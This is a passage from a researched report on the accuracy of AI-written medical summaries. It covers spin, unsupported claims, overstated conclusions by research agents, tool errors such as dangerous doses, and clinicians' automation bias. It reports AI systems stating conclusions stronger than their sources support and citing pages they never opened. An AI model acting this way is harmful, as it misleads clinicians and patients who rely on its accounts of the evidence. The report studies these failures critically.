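Spin appears in about 60% of abstracts of trials with no statistically significant result for the primary outcome, according to earlier research cited by Yun and colleagues. When they tested models on pairs of cancer abstracts, spin raised the models' ratings of a treatment's benefit by 3.38 points out of 10 on average, compared with 0.71 points for human experts.

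Part of the shift in the models' ratings may be reasonable, because the rewritten abstracts sometimes contain results that the originals left out. In the breast cancer example, the neutral version adds the death rates and the time until treatment failed. A careful reader might change a rating because of these facts as well as the new wording. But the experts read the same pairs, so the added results do not explain why the models' ratings moved nearly five times as far as the experts' did.

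Better prompts reduced the effect. Telling the models whether each abstract contained spin cut the average gap from 3.38 to 1.94 points. Giving each model its own earlier verdict instead cut the gap only to 2.59, probably because the models had identified spin correctly just 67% of the time on average. Asking the model to look for spin and then rate the treatment, all in one prompt, worked best. It cut the gap to 1.14, still above the experts' 0.71. GPT-4o Mini, for example, had rated one treatment 7 after reading the abstract with spin and 3 after reading the neutral one. With the combined prompt, it gave 4 and 2.

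These improvements were less reliable in a second test, on 150 abstracts from orthopaedics, emergency medicine and obesity research. GPT-4o wrote the neutral versions instead of a team of experts. The initial gap was smaller, at 1.99 points. Correct labels reduced it to 1.05, but the models' own verdicts made no difference, and the combined prompt helped less than it had with the cancer abstracts. GPT-4o may have left some spin in its versions, which would make the pairs more alike and the gap smaller. No experts rated this second set, so the evidence that models are more susceptible than experts comes only from tests of now-old models on 30 pairs of cancer abstracts.

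Models do better when the question has a definite answer. Koechli, Dennstädt and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for Supporting Clear Writing and Detecting Spin*, asked three OpenAI models whether 250 cancer trials had met their primary outcomes. The strongest, o1, answered correctly for 92% of the trials when given only the abstract's conclusions and 97% when given the title and full abstract. GPT-3.5 Turbo reached only 90% with the full abstract.

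The team examined ten unsuccessful trials that o1 had called successful when given only the conclusions but had classified correctly when given the full abstract. In six, the conclusions did not mention the primary outcome. In two others, the conclusions clearly named the better treatment, but o1 had apparently mistaken the comparison treatment for the one being tested. A system that reads only conclusions will repeat such mistakes in its summaries, and giving it the rest of the abstract is a simple remedy.

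Software could also flag suspect trials before a model summarises them. In *Detecting Spin in Clinical Trials with Large Language Models*, Ajdovec, Robnik-Šikonja and Šuster (2026) studied outcome switching, in which researchers emphasise a different outcome from the one they named in advance. Open models were 90% accurate at judging whether two outcomes matched, but smaller, older models trained specifically for the task did better.

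### Summaries for doctors, patients and payers

Most of these experiments used abstracts, which already contain an interpretation of the trial. In *Faithful by Design*, Williams (2026) instead used the results that researchers had posted in ClinicalTrials.gov, the American trial registry. He chose 200 completed trials: 146 of cancer treatments, 34 in mental health and 20 in type 2 diabetes. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each summarised every trial separately for healthcare providers, patients, and the payers that decide which treatments to cover. The resulting 1,800 summaries were 150 to 200 words long. Williams instructed the models to use only the trial record and to note when data were missing.

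A human annotator then scored some of the output from 1 (clear violation) to 3 (full faithfulness) on factual accuracy, coverage of outcomes, reporting of risks, statistical integrity, unsupported claims and selective reporting. The output did worst on unsupported claims, averaging 1.55, compared with 2.29 for factual accuracy, 2.71 for selective reporting and 2.73 for statistical integrity. The three models had similar patterns of scores. No audience consistently received more faithful summaries, though unsupported claims were a slightly bigger problem in summaries for patients.

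A score of 1.55 is poor, especially since Williams set the temperature to 0, which had reduced overgeneralisation in the earlier study. The source material may be partly responsible, because the models received seven fields from each record, such as the title, the number of participants and the outcome results, but no separate field for side effects. A model writing for a doctor therefore often had to state that safety information was missing or fill the gap from elsewhere.

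The result is also much less reliable than the 1,800 summaries suggest, because a single annotator scored only 51 pairs. Nobody else scored them, so it is unknown how often another person would have agreed.

Press coverage of this study has cited a figure of 45%, which is not in the paper. The closest printed number is 44%, which Williams quotes from separate research on AI-written clinical notes as the share of hallucinations that reviewers considered major. For 51 scores of 1, 2 or 3 to average 1.55, between 23 and 37 of them must have been 1, so clear violations affected roughly 45% to 73% of the scored sample. The press figure could be the bottom of that range, but it would still rest on one person's judgement of 51 pairs.

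Williams also tested whether *retrieval* would help, by giving the models ten related research abstracts as background for each trial. A small language model then estimated the probability that the trial record supported each sentence. The share of sentences with a probability above one half rose by 1.3 percentage points, which is about one more supported sentence in every eight summaries of ten sentences each. The gain is statistically significant because the test covered 1,800 pairs of summaries, but it is too small for a reader to notice.

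The results also don't show that retrieval reduced the main problem, unsupported claims. The automated scores had almost no correlation with the annotator's scores for these claims (−0.06, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 none), and nobody scored the new summaries by hand. The extra abstracts may even have given the models more material from outside the trial record.

Zorcic and colleagues found far fewer errors in the later issues of their newsletter. They checked 30 summaries from September and October 2025 for seven facts: sample size, patients, treatment, comparison, primary outcome, blinding (whether participants or researchers knew who received which treatment) and use of a placebo. Each fact was wrong in at most two summaries (6.7%), and four were never wrong. But they did not check the size of the benefit or any side effects, so a summary that reported a fall in bleeding instead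 of a rise would have passed.

### Headache specialists against three models

The Journal Watch comparison measured only how broadly experts and models worded their conclusions. In *Ten Headache Specialists versus Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Literature Summarization*, Lozano, Ihara and colleagues (2026) had specialists judge the overall quality of summaries. Ten headache specialists each wrote a 200- to 300-word answer, with references, to one clinical question. A system that searched PubMed, a database of medical papers, answered the same questions using Claude Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1. Each specialist then judged all four answers to each of five questions that colleagues had answered, without knowing who or what had written them. They started from 10 points for correctness, completeness and conciseness, took off a point for each flaw, and rated usefulness separately.

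| Average score out of 10 | Specialists | Sonnet | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 9.14 | 9.12 | 8.16 | 8.56 |
| Completeness | 8.86 | 8.40 | 8.26 | 7.86 |
| Conciseness | 9.52 | 9.52 | 8.76 | 8.48 |
| Usefulness | 8.14 | 7.34 | 6.60 | 6.12 |

Sonnet's answers were as correct as the specialists', and reviewers took off fewer points for fabricated content in them than in their colleagues' answers. The gap in usefulness was larger but just short of statistical significance (p = 0.057). With 50 ratings per author type, the study could easily have missed a real difference. Reviewers ranked the specialist's answer first in 26 of 50 cases.

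The reviewers also identified the human answer among the four 64% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from guessing, though the researchers describe this as sometimes difficult. Reviewers praised answers that cited landmark trials, gave doses, and interpreted the evidence for a clinician instead of listing findings. One reviewer who had correctly identified the specialist's answer thought GPT-4o's might be more useful because it gave dosing ranges.

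These results are consistent with the Journal Watch comparison. A headache specialist who reads "the drug reduces attacks" may see nothing to correct because they already know which patients the trials covered, which a reader from another field may not know. The AI answers date from early 2025 and all ten questions concerned headache, so the study is weak evidence about current models or about specialties where reviewers would disagree more.

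AI has also done fairly well in other comparisons with experts. *No significant differences between large language model prompting strategies and human experts* examined summaries of an expert consensus on rehabilitation after knee injuries, a different task from reporting a trial's numbers. *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) tested GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 models on research papers about microbes and cancer. Their longer answers captured most of the key points that three experts had made, but a weakness of the test is that GPT-5 graded the answers, including its own. Asked to find errors in how the papers presented their results, GPT-5 caught one of the four that people had found, plus three that the human evaluator had missed. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 Nano also reported errors that were invented or distorted.

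### Models released in 2026

Newer models still overstate evidence. In *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026) examined research reports by seven AI systems for what they call *smoothing*, which is drawing a conclusion that some of the evidence supports but that is stronger or broader than the evidence as a whole allows. The questions were not specifically medical, but a medical summary makes the same error when it concludes from trials with mixed results that a drug works.

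Their method first extracts a report's main conclusions. For each conclusion, one AI agent searches the cited documents for support, and another searches for anything that limits or contradicts it. A model then groups the evidence by topic and scores the conclusion from 1, for no smoothing, to 5. The researchers treat a conclusion that scores 3 or more as materially misleading.

On the largest of the four sets of questions, the share of conclusions with a smoothing score of 3 or more was 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 29% for GPT-5.6 Luna, 52% for Claude Opus 5.5, 60% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 93% for Gemini Deep Research. Severe smoothing, a score of 4 or 5, affected 2% to 6% of conclusions by the GPT and Claude models but 35% of Gemini's. The method may be stricter than a human reader would be, because an AI agent looks for counterevidence and another model does the scoring, so the differences between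 systems are more informative than the absolute rates.

Singha Roy and colleagues attribute some of the smoothing to systems that cite pages without opening them. But Luna opened only 19% of the pages it cited and was still among the systems least prone to smoothing, so reading more pages cannot fully solve the problem.

In 2025, Peters and Chin-Yee found that Claude models stayed closest to their sources and recommended them for summarising science. In the newer test, however, OpenAI's models overstated the evidence less often than Claude. The tasks were different, so this does not prove that the ranking has reversed, but it is a good reason not to choose a medical summariser based on an old comparison. Grawitch ran the only retest of the 2025 prompts on later models, using a single article with ChatGPT 5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The same generalisations did not reliably appear, a result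 he rightly calls anecdotal.

### Why the rates cannot be compared

It is tempting to line these results up and ask which is the true error rate. The experiments measured different things.

| Experiment | What the researchers counted | What they compared it with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peters and Chin-Yee | Summaries with a conclusion broader than the source's | The abstract's wording | 8% to 73% for newer models, medical abstracts |
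| Yun and colleagues | Change in the rated benefit of a treatment | A neutral version of the same abstract | 3.38 points out of 10 |
| Williams | Scores from 1 to 3 for six kinds of faithfulness | The registry record | 1.55 for unsupported claims |
| Zorcic and colleagues | Wrong facts of seven specified kinds | The abstract | 0% to 6.7% for each fact |
| Lozano and colleagues | Flaws that a specialist noticed | The specialist's knowledge of the field | 9.12 out of 10 for Sonnet's correctness |
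| Singha Roy and colleagues | Conclusions stronger than the evidence | All the documents the report cited | 27% to 93% on the largest set of questions |

A model's error rate can be several times higher when measured per summary than per sentence. Suppose that 2% of its sentences contain an error and each summary has ten sentences. If errors occur independently, the chance that a summary has no errors is 0.98¹⁰, or about 82%, so about 18% of summaries will contain at least one. If errors tend to occur in the same summaries, the per-summary rate will be lower, so converting one rate into the other requires the original data.

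The choice of source matters as much, because a summary that omits a side effect may match the abstract but be incomplete compared with the registry record.

The same sentence can count as an error under one definition and not under another. A model might summarise the example trial as, "In adults without kidney disease, 5 mg a day reduces heart attacks compared with placebo." Peters and Chin-Yee would count this as an overgeneralisation if the abstract used the past tense. Zorcic and colleagues, who checked 30 summaries, would find no error because the patients, treatment, comparison and outcome are correct and their method did not count missing facts. A specialist using the headache rubric would probably take off a point for leaving out the bleeding. If a model wrote only summaries like this one, its error rate would be 100% by the first method and 0% by the second.

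## How clinicians use AI summaries and which errors they miss

A wrong summary leads to a wrong prescription only if a clinician asks a question, gets the wrong answer, accepts it and acts on it. Suppose a doctor asks whether the drug in the example trial would help a patient who once had a bleeding ulcer, and the answer includes the fall in heart attacks but leaves out the rise in major bleeding. The doctor might still open the trial report and see the bleeding figures, or a pharmacist who knows about the ulcer might question the prescription. Each of these safeguards catches some errors better than others.

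### Asking the question

Just over half (51.9%) of the questions that US clinicians send to OpenEvidence concern a decision about a particular patient, according to Common Sense Family Doctor's *How are clinicians utilizing AI to answer medical questions?* (2026). A wrong answer to one of these questions can lead to a wrong prescription within minutes. The other questions concern general knowledge, guidelines, teaching materials, insurance letters and similar tasks.

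The wording of the question limits how useful the answer can be. If the doctor doesn't mention that the patient has kidney disease, even a faithful summary of the example trial could lead to a dangerous prescription, because the trial included nobody with that condition. If the doctor has the wrong diagnosis, an accurate summary of the best treatment for it makes the mistake more convincing. *Your errors and the chatbot's errors stack up* (Seugling, 2026) reports on a JAMA Internal Medicine paper that argues that clinicians' reasoning errors and chatbots' errors add up instead of cancelling out. OpenEvidence also often assumes that a user practises in the United States unless the question says otherwise, according to the University of Toronto library staff's review, *OpenEvidence*.

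Clinicians can prevent some of these errors by asking a more detailed question, and software may soon supply details they forget to type. In December 2026, OpenEvidence began offering US hospitals free integration with their electronic patient records, according to *OpenEvidence rolls out free EHR integration for US hospitals* (Hughes, 2026). A tool with access to the record could find the kidney disease there, but it would then have to summarise both the record and the research correctly.

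### Errors in the answer

Jessica Bergsbaken, who teaches pharmacy at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, and her colleagues asked OpenEvidence specific questions about drug treatment and published its mistakes in 2026. UW School of Pharmacy's *UW Researchers Flag Errors in Popular AI Clinical Tool* (2026) describes two of them. The tool recommended a dangerously high dose of a heart medication, and it answered a question about managing a miscarriage by summarising research that did not apply.

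A clinician can catch the first mistake by checking the usual dose in a standard drug reference. To catch the second, someone has to open the cited study and compare its patients and treatments with those in the question. Earlier research had largely overlooked errors in how the tool summarises its sources, according to a health librarians' blog, WHSLA's *Article of Interest* (2026).

Bergsbaken and colleagues show that such mistakes happen, but they chose the questions themselves and tested only a handful of cases, so their study cannot show how often the tool would answer similar questions correctly. Studies that do give a rate have other weaknesses. In *Promise or Precaution*, eleven clinicians in six countries ran standardised searches on ten common conditions. The authors rated the results themselves and judged about 88% "completely" or "almost entirely" accurate, but an answer that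 is almost entirely accurate can still contain the wrong dose.

The mistakes are compatible with the citation audit by Lotan and colleagues. The audit confirmed no fabricated references and found attribution errors in only three abstracts, but it did not test whether the papers supported the claims, so an answer that summarised a real but irrelevant study about miscarriage could have passed. *OpenEvidence Clinical Question-Answering Platform*, a systematic review of eleven evaluations, also describes genuine citations alongside errors of interpretation. Clicking on a reference only to confirm that it exists therefore gives clinicians little protection against these errors.

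It is unclear whether general chatbots are safer than clinical tools. In June 2026, Vishwanath and colleagues at NYU Langone Health published a study in Nature Medicine that compared advanced versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude with two clinical tools, OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, on three sets of clinical questions. *Clinical chatbots are taking medicine by storm. Should doctors trust them?* (Palmer, 2026) reports that the clinical tools did worse. On one set of questions, they did only about as well as Google's automatic search overviews, according to the study's abstract, as quoted in UBC Wiki's *Open Evidence*. AusDoc's *‘Irredeemable flaws’* reports that OpenEvidence accused the researchers of bias and "irredeemable" flaws in their methods.

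The company has an interest in dismissing the study, but another group of researchers got the opposite result. Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) found in *First, do NOHARM* that four clinical tools made fewer severe errors than general models. The way researchers access a product may affect its score. Wu and colleagues ran their main tests through developer interfaces. Every product they also tested by entering cases by hand scored lower that way, but they ran those manual tests slightly earlier, so software updates could also explain the gap. Both comparisons predate the models that OpenEvidence released in September 2026. One of those models scored 100% on MedQA, a standard test of medical knowledge, according to Bruce (2026) in *OpenEvidence's new model achieves 1st perfect score on medical AI benchmark*, but a perfect exam score is poor evidence that a tool applies the right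 trial to a given patient.

AI tools other than OpenEvidence also make dose errors. In October 2026, Doximity, a competitor, reported that general models often get doses wrong, sometimes dangerously, and that its own dose-checking tool did better (Hughes, 2026, *Popular AI models get medication doses wrong, some dangerously*). The finding is plausible, but Doximity gains from it, so an independent test would be stronger evidence.

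Developers can remove some errors before a clinician sees the answer by having a second model review it. Wu and colleagues found that this helped only when the final reviewer was a strong model. Models also improved other models' answers more than their own, by an average of 2.6 percentage points on the study's main score. Models from different companies probably make different mistakes, so one can correct errors that another missed.

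### Deciding whether to check

Clinicians have little time for checking. Around 2000, researchers observed 103 family physicians and recorded 1,101 questions that came up during patient care. The physicians looked for answers to only 36% of them and averaged less than two minutes per search, according to Common Sense Family Doctor. In a 2022 study of 31 generalist physicians, online resources could answer 93% of clinical questions, but finding an answer took more than five minutes for 32% of questions. AI tools are attractive because they remove most of that search, but opening a trial report to verify the answer takes up much of the time saved.

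A busy clinician is therefore likely to check only when something looks wrong. Sensible Medicine's *Behind the Magic* suggests two warning signs: citations from 2011 with nothing from the last two years, and a confident answer on a topic the reader knows is disputed among experts. The second sign helps only readers who know the field, but 70% of surgeons' questions to OpenEvidence concern nonsurgical topics.

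Doctors are least likely to question an answer that agrees with their plan. A 2025 study examined OpenEvidence's recommendations for five primary care patients with common chronic conditions. Physician reviewers rated the recommendations highly but noted that they generally reinforced the doctors' plans instead of changing them. Five patients are too few to prove much, but the systematic review of eleven evaluations reports the same tendency. Reinforcement is harmless unless the plan is bad, in which case it gives the doctor less reason to look further.

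Favourable wording, or spin, can mislead clinicians even in their own field. In a study published in 2014, Boutron, Altman and colleagues randomly assigned 300 clinicians to read an abstract with spin or one without. All the abstracts reported trials of cancer treatments whose main result was not statistically significant. Spin raised the clinicians' ratings of the treatments by 0.71 points out of 10 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 1.35).

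The clinicians who read the spin were also more interested in reading the full article, by 0.77 points (0.08 to 1.47), so an enthusiastic summary may sometimes lead clinicians to check the article and discover the spin. But interested clinicians may not go on to read it, and both intervals come close to zero. People wrote all of these abstracts, so the trial is only indirect evidence about AI. It is still relevant because a model that repeats an abstract's spin gives the clinician much the same wording.

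Tools can encourage checks by making them faster, for instance by showing the relevant passage from the trial beside each claim. OpenEvidence grades evidence from A (strong) to D (minimal), and a D might prompt a clinician to look more closely, while an A might discourage a check. Seugling's newsletter recommends checking the dose first and then opening the source, which is a sensible order because a wrong dose is quick to find and can do serious harm.

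Whether clinicians check an answer matters as much as how well they check it. If they checked a random half of all answers and caught 80% of the errors in that half, they would catch only 40% of all errors.

### Which errors reviewers catch

Most studies of how people check AI-written text concern documents about individual patients, not summaries of trials. *Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (Yesil, 2026), a medRxiv preprint, describes a randomised trial from October 2026 in a children's emergency department. The trial assigned the families of 153 children to receive discharge papers that either came from a standard template or were drafted by a language model and then reviewed by a clinician. The researchers analysed 117 cases, 58 of them with AI drafts.

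Clinicians edited 48 of the 58 drafts. They removed 18 of the 22 unsupported statements the model had added, but corrected only 6 of the 22 abbreviations it had expanded wrongly. An abbreviation such as "MS" can mean multiple sclerosis or mitral stenosis (a narrowed heart valve), and either expansion looks normal. The samples are small, but the difference is too large to be due to chance alone. The 95% intervals for the share of errors caught are roughly 61% to 93% for unsupported statements and 13% to 48% for abbreviations.

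This result suggests that readers of a trial summary would miss altered details more often than added claims. A clinician might wonder where an invented claim about strokes came from. Writing 50 mg for 5 mg, or reversing the direction of the bleeding result, replaces one plausible detail with another, much as a wrongly expanded abbreviation does. The comparison is limited because the clinicians had treated the children and knew their cases. A doctor reading a summary of an unfamiliar trial lacks that knowledge and would probably catch fewer errors of both kinds.

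Reviewers judged none of the discrepancies in the 117 final medical records to be seriously consequential. This is encouraging but doesn't establish that serious errors are rare. If 5% of AI-assisted records contained a serious error, a sample of 58 would have about a 5% chance of including none. Families understood the AI-assisted papers about as well as the conventional ones.

Physicians did worse in a 2025 simulation by Biro and colleagues. Twenty primary care physicians reviewed AI-drafted replies to 18 patient messages, and the researchers had planted an inaccuracy or a potentially harmful omission in four of the drafts. Seven to nine of the 20 physicians sent each faulty draft unedited, and 13 to 15 failed to address each error adequately, according to Epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025). Yet 15 of the 20 considered the drafts safe.

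Medical Economics reports that the researchers proposed several explanations, including heavy workloads and automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output even when it is wrong. The simulation could not distinguish between these explanations. Every physician worked from AI drafts, so there was no comparison group to show how many of the same mistakes physicians would make when writing replies themselves.

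*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect of wrong AI advice on diagnosis. In this randomized study, 44 physicians in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. One group saw the original recommendations, and the other saw versions with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. The second group's diagnostic reasoning scores were about 14 percentage points lower after statistical adjustment. All of the physicians had completed 20 hours of AI training, including how to evaluate its output critically, so such training does not remove the problem. The researchers tested diagnostic recommendations rather than summaries and wrote the errors themselves, so the size of the effect may differ for errors that models make on their own in summaries.

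Editing can also make a good draft worse. In South Korea, six emergency physicians produced discharge notes for 50 cases, both by hand and by editing a language model's drafts. According to JUCM, a journal of urgent care medicine, the edited notes scored higher than the handwritten ones on every measure, such as correctness (4.38 against 4.20 out of 5). But they were less complete than the unedited drafts (4.23 against 4.34). The difference is small, but it shows that physicians can remove useful information while looking for mistakes. A hospital that counts only the errors they remove would not notice this loss.

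### Acting on the answer

An error that the clinician misses may still be caught before it reaches the patient. Ordering software can warn about a dose above a set limit, and a pharmacist can question it. These safeguards are well suited to the heart-drug error that Bergsbaken and colleagues found. They are much less likely to stop a normal dose prescribed to a patient who has little to gain from the drug, because the mistake is in the doctor's reason for prescribing it, not in the prescription itself.

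NOHARM estimates what could happen if a clinician followed an AI system's advice exactly and no safeguard caught its errors. Wu and colleagues based it on 100 questions that primary care doctors at Stanford had sent to specialists, with details changed to protect the patients. They listed 4,249 possible actions across the cases, such as ordering a test or starting an antibiotic, and three physicians independently rated the benefit or harm of each. A system makes a severe error if it recommends an action that all three consider severely harmful, or leaves out one whose omission all three consider severely harmful.

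The 2026 version compares 20 language models and four clinical tools. Depending on the system, 2.9% to 24.6% of cases had a severe error, and more than 80% of the severe errors were omissions. An AI grader scored the answers, and its agreement with physicians (0.80, where 1 is perfect agreement) was about the same as physicians' agreement with one another (0.78). Performance fell when the researchers added or changed details that should not have affected the advice.

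For comparison, the researchers calculated that doing nothing at all carried a potential for severe harm in 37% of cases. Every system did better than that. But in the other 63% of cases, no single omission could count as severe, which makes the worst system's 24.6% look worse. If about four-fifths of its severe failures were omissions, then in every 100 cases it missed something crucial in roughly 20 of the 37 where there was something crucial to miss. The best system did so in at most three of those 37.

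The scoring was strict in that the grader often counted an action as missing when the answer implied it without stating it. Many of the omissions, of all severities, also concerned counselling and follow-up, which a doctor might arrange without being told. But requiring all three physicians to agree kept some serious errors out of the severe category. The cases were puzzling outpatient problems, so the percentages may not apply to routine visits or hospital care.

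NOHARM tests what a system recommends after reading about a patient, not how well it summarises a trial report. A system might summarise trials faithfully but forget to recommend an urgent blood test, or give sound advice based on a misquoted trial. The range from 2.9% to 24.6% is therefore not an error rate for medical summaries. The finding about omissions is still a warning for people who check summaries.

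A doctor working without AI is a fairer comparison than doing nothing, because few doctors would do nothing when faced with a difficult case. Wu and colleagues made this comparison in a randomised study of 101 US physicians in internal, family and emergency medicine and general practice. Each physician wrote plans for six NOHARM cases: two without AI, two with access to GPT-5.4 through a chat window, and two with any resource they liked. Plans scored modestly higher in both conditions that allowed AI, but still below those of the leading models used alone.

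Many physicians made little use of the model they were given. Those who consulted it averaged 1.8 exchanges per case and often left its good recommendations out of their plans. If they had added everything GPT-5.4 recommended, they would have outscored both their own plans and the model, evidently because the physicians and the model missed different things.

The physicians in the study by Wu and colleagues ignored correct advice, while those in the study by Qazi and colleagues followed bad advice. The same doctor may do both, accepting a wrong statement that fits the plan and ignoring a correct one that doesn't. Wu and colleagues planted no errors in the model's answers, so their study cannot show how often physicians would have acted on harmful advice. Accepting every recommendation would have raised scores with this model on these cases, but doing so routinely would remove the clinician's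 check on the model's errors.

### Injuries and potential harm

None of these studies traced an injury to a clinician's use of a wrong AI summary. Bergsbaken and colleagues got the dangerous dose by asking the tool test questions, Biro and colleagues used simulated messages, and Wu and colleagues state that their harm rates are not rates of real clinical events. The discharge trial involved real patients, but its researchers did not track the patients' long-term health. The evidence is therefore almost entirely about potential harm, which is the harm an error could cause if nobody corrected it.

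The lack of injuries traced to AI summaries is weak evidence that the summaries are safe, because many such injuries would be almost impossible to recognise. Suppose doctors read a summary of the example trial without the bleeding figures and gave the drug to 1,000 people who would have refused it if they had known the risk. If their risks matched those in the trial, about 20 of them would have a major bleed within two years, compared with 10 without the drug. Nobody could tell which 10 of the 20 bleeds the drug had caused. Each would look like a known side effect, and the patient's record might not mention that the doctor had relied on an AI summary.

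A tenfold overdose is easier to trace than an overstated benefit or a missing side effect, because the wrong number stays in the prescription and the patient may fall ill soon after taking the drug. Wrong doses will therefore probably be overrepresented among the injuries that come to light, and a hospital that waits for incident reports before acting would learn mainly about the errors that are easiest to notice.

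## How wrong summaries affect patients

Patients can act on a wrong summary without anyone else seeing the decision. They need a prescriber to start most drugs, but they can stop one, change their diet, skip a test or turn down a place in a clinical trial on their own. Pharmacists and ordering software catch many of the wrong doses that doctors prescribe, but they have no chance to catch these mistakes.

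Someone taking the drug from the example trial might read that it "doubles the risk of serious bleeding" and stop taking it. The statement is true, but if 1,000 people like those in the trial stopped the drug, they would have about 20 more heart attacks and 10 fewer major bleeds over two years. Someone invited to join a second trial might read that the drug "saves lives" and decline because they might get the placebo. The first trial found no clear difference in deaths, which is a good reason to run another.

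Patients also have fewer ways to check what they read. The full trial report may cost money, and most people have never had to interpret a confidence interval. They know their own history better than any clinician, so they would notice if a summary of their medical record mentioned an operation they never had, but that knowledge doesn't help them check a summary of a trial.

Any injuries to patients are hard to trace, as with clinicians' mistakes. *The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes a 60-year-old man who consulted ChatGPT about removing chloride from his diet. He replaced table salt (sodium chloride) with sodium bromide, and went to hospital with paranoia and hallucinations from bromide poisoning. His doctors learned about the chatbot only after days of treatment, when he was well enough to tell them. They could not retrieve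 the conversation, so nobody knows whether ChatGPT recommended eating bromide or mentioned it in some other context. This was an unusual poisoning that doctors had reason to investigate, but a patient who reads an incorrect answer that a symptom is harmless may never connect a late diagnosis with it.

### Google's AI Overviews

An investigation by The Guardian (2026), published in January, found false and misleading health information in some of Google's AI Overviews. One overview advised people with pancreatic cancer to avoid high-fat foods. Experts told the newspaper that this was the opposite of what these patients need.

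The pancreas makes enzymes that digest food, including lipase, which breaks down fat. A tumour can block the duct that carries these enzymes to the gut, and surgery can remove much of the tissue that makes them. Fat then passes through undigested, and the patient loses weight. The usual treatment is replacement enzymes, taken with meals so that the body can absorb a high-energy diet. Eating less fat may ease the cramps and greasy stools, but fat has about nine kilocalories per gram, more than twice as many as protein or carbohydrate. Someone who cuts out 50 grams a day and eats nothing in its place loses about 450 kilocalories a day. Many people with pancreatic cancer are already losing weight and muscle, and those who become too weak may be unable to have surgery or finish chemotherapy. The damage would build up over weeks and look like an effect of the cancer.

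Other overviews gave normal ranges for liver blood tests without accounting for nationality, sex, ethnicity or age, according to TechBriefly's *Google removes AI Overviews from medical queries* (2026). If an overview put the upper limit for a liver enzyme at 50 units when the laboratory's limit for women was 35, a woman with a result of 42 would think it was normal and might skip the follow-up appointment. In a third case, an overview listed the Pap smear as a test for vaginal cancer. The smear looks for abnormal cells in the cervix, so a woman with symptoms of vaginal cancer and a recent clear smear might believe her doctors had ruled the disease out.

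Google replied that many of the examples were incomplete screenshots, and that the overviews linked to reputable sources and recommended expert advice. The missing text could matter if it contained the right qualification. The defense about links is weaker, because a summary can link to reputable sources and still be inaccurate. Clinicians on Google's staff also assess disputed cases, according to Observatorio Global UDLAP's *Google removes some of its AI summaries*.

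Google then removed the overviews for two searches about normal results for "liver blood tests" and "liver function tests", but variations such as "lft reference range" still produced one at first. Android Authority's *Google removes AI Overviews results that gave 'alarming' medical advice* (2026) notes that the removal covered specific phrases, not health searches as a whole. It therefore protected only people who typed those phrases. Google would not discuss individual removals but confirmed that it acts when overviews lack context or break its policies, according to IBTimes UK's *Google AI Health Overviews May Fail Patients When Medical Advice Matters Most*.

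Google has also said that its overviews tell people when to seek expert advice or verify the information. Gregory's follow-up in the Guardian, *Google puts users at risk by downplaying health disclaimers under AI Overviews*, reports that Google plays these warnings down. A more prominent warning would help somewhat, but a patient with pancreatic cancer would not learn from general advice to see a doctor that the dietary advice was wrong, and people rarely make an appointment to ask what they may eat.

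The journalists went looking for bad overviews, so their cases don't show how common such errors are. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026), an audit of overviews in general, found that one in nine claims lacked support in the cited sources, as Petrova (2026) reports in *Over 10 percent of factual claims in Google's AI search summaries*. This rate doesn't measure dangerous medical errors, because an unsupported claim may be true, and the liver ranges could have misled readers even if they had matched the cited page exactly.

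### How often chatbots mislead patients

In an audit published in BMJ Open in April 2026, Tiller and colleagues tried to measure how often chatbots give misleading health advice. They asked ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek, Meta AI and Grok 50 questions each about cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance. They called an answer problematic if it could plausibly lead a layperson to an ineffective treatment, or to harm if followed without professional guidance. Half of the 250 answers met that definition, and about 20% were highly problematic, according to BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions "somewhat" or "highly" problematic*.

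The researchers wrote the questions to push the chatbots towards misinformation, and they acknowledge that this may have inflated the rate. Open-ended questions, which typically asked for a list, produced 40 of the 49 highly problematic answers, and questions with a fixed answer produced the other nine. A patient is more likely to ask an open-ended question such as "Which treatments help?" than to give the chatbot a choice of answers.

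Results also varied greatly by subject. epocrates' *Confident answers, shaky facts* (2026) reports that 22% of the answers about vaccines and 26% of those about cancer were problematic. Since half of all the answers were problematic, the rate for the other three subjects must have been about two-thirds. The chatbots declined to answer only two of the 250 questions.

Tiller and colleagues tested the chatbots in February 2025, and newer ones have done better on an easier subject. *Artificial intelligence chatbots provide inadequately transparent and readable patient information* examined 44 answers about a wrist injury. Eight contained an inaccurate or misleading statement, four from Copilot and four from Gemini 3.5 Flash, and the researchers judged none of the 44 potentially harmful. ChatGPT 5.5 and Perplexity made no errors, but each gave only 11 answers, and a chatbot with a true error rate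 of 24% would still get all 11 right about 5% of the time. The improvement may also be partly due to the subject, since wrist injuries attract much less misinformation than stem cells.

Draelos and colleagues tested four model families on the kind of questions patients ask when seeking medical advice. The share of unsafe answers ranged from 5% for Claude to 13% for GPT-4o and Llama, according to *Comparative Evaluation of ChatGPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and DeepSeek-V3.2 for Rosacea-Related Information*. *The risks of AI-generated health advice* (2026), an editorial in eClinicalMedicine, describes failures in a test of the same four families. One answer left out the emergency precautions for a miscarriage, and another recommended giving infants water, which can dangerously dilute the salt in a young baby's blood. A parent who knew the danger would reject the advice about water, but the missing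 miscarriage precautions would be much harder to notice.

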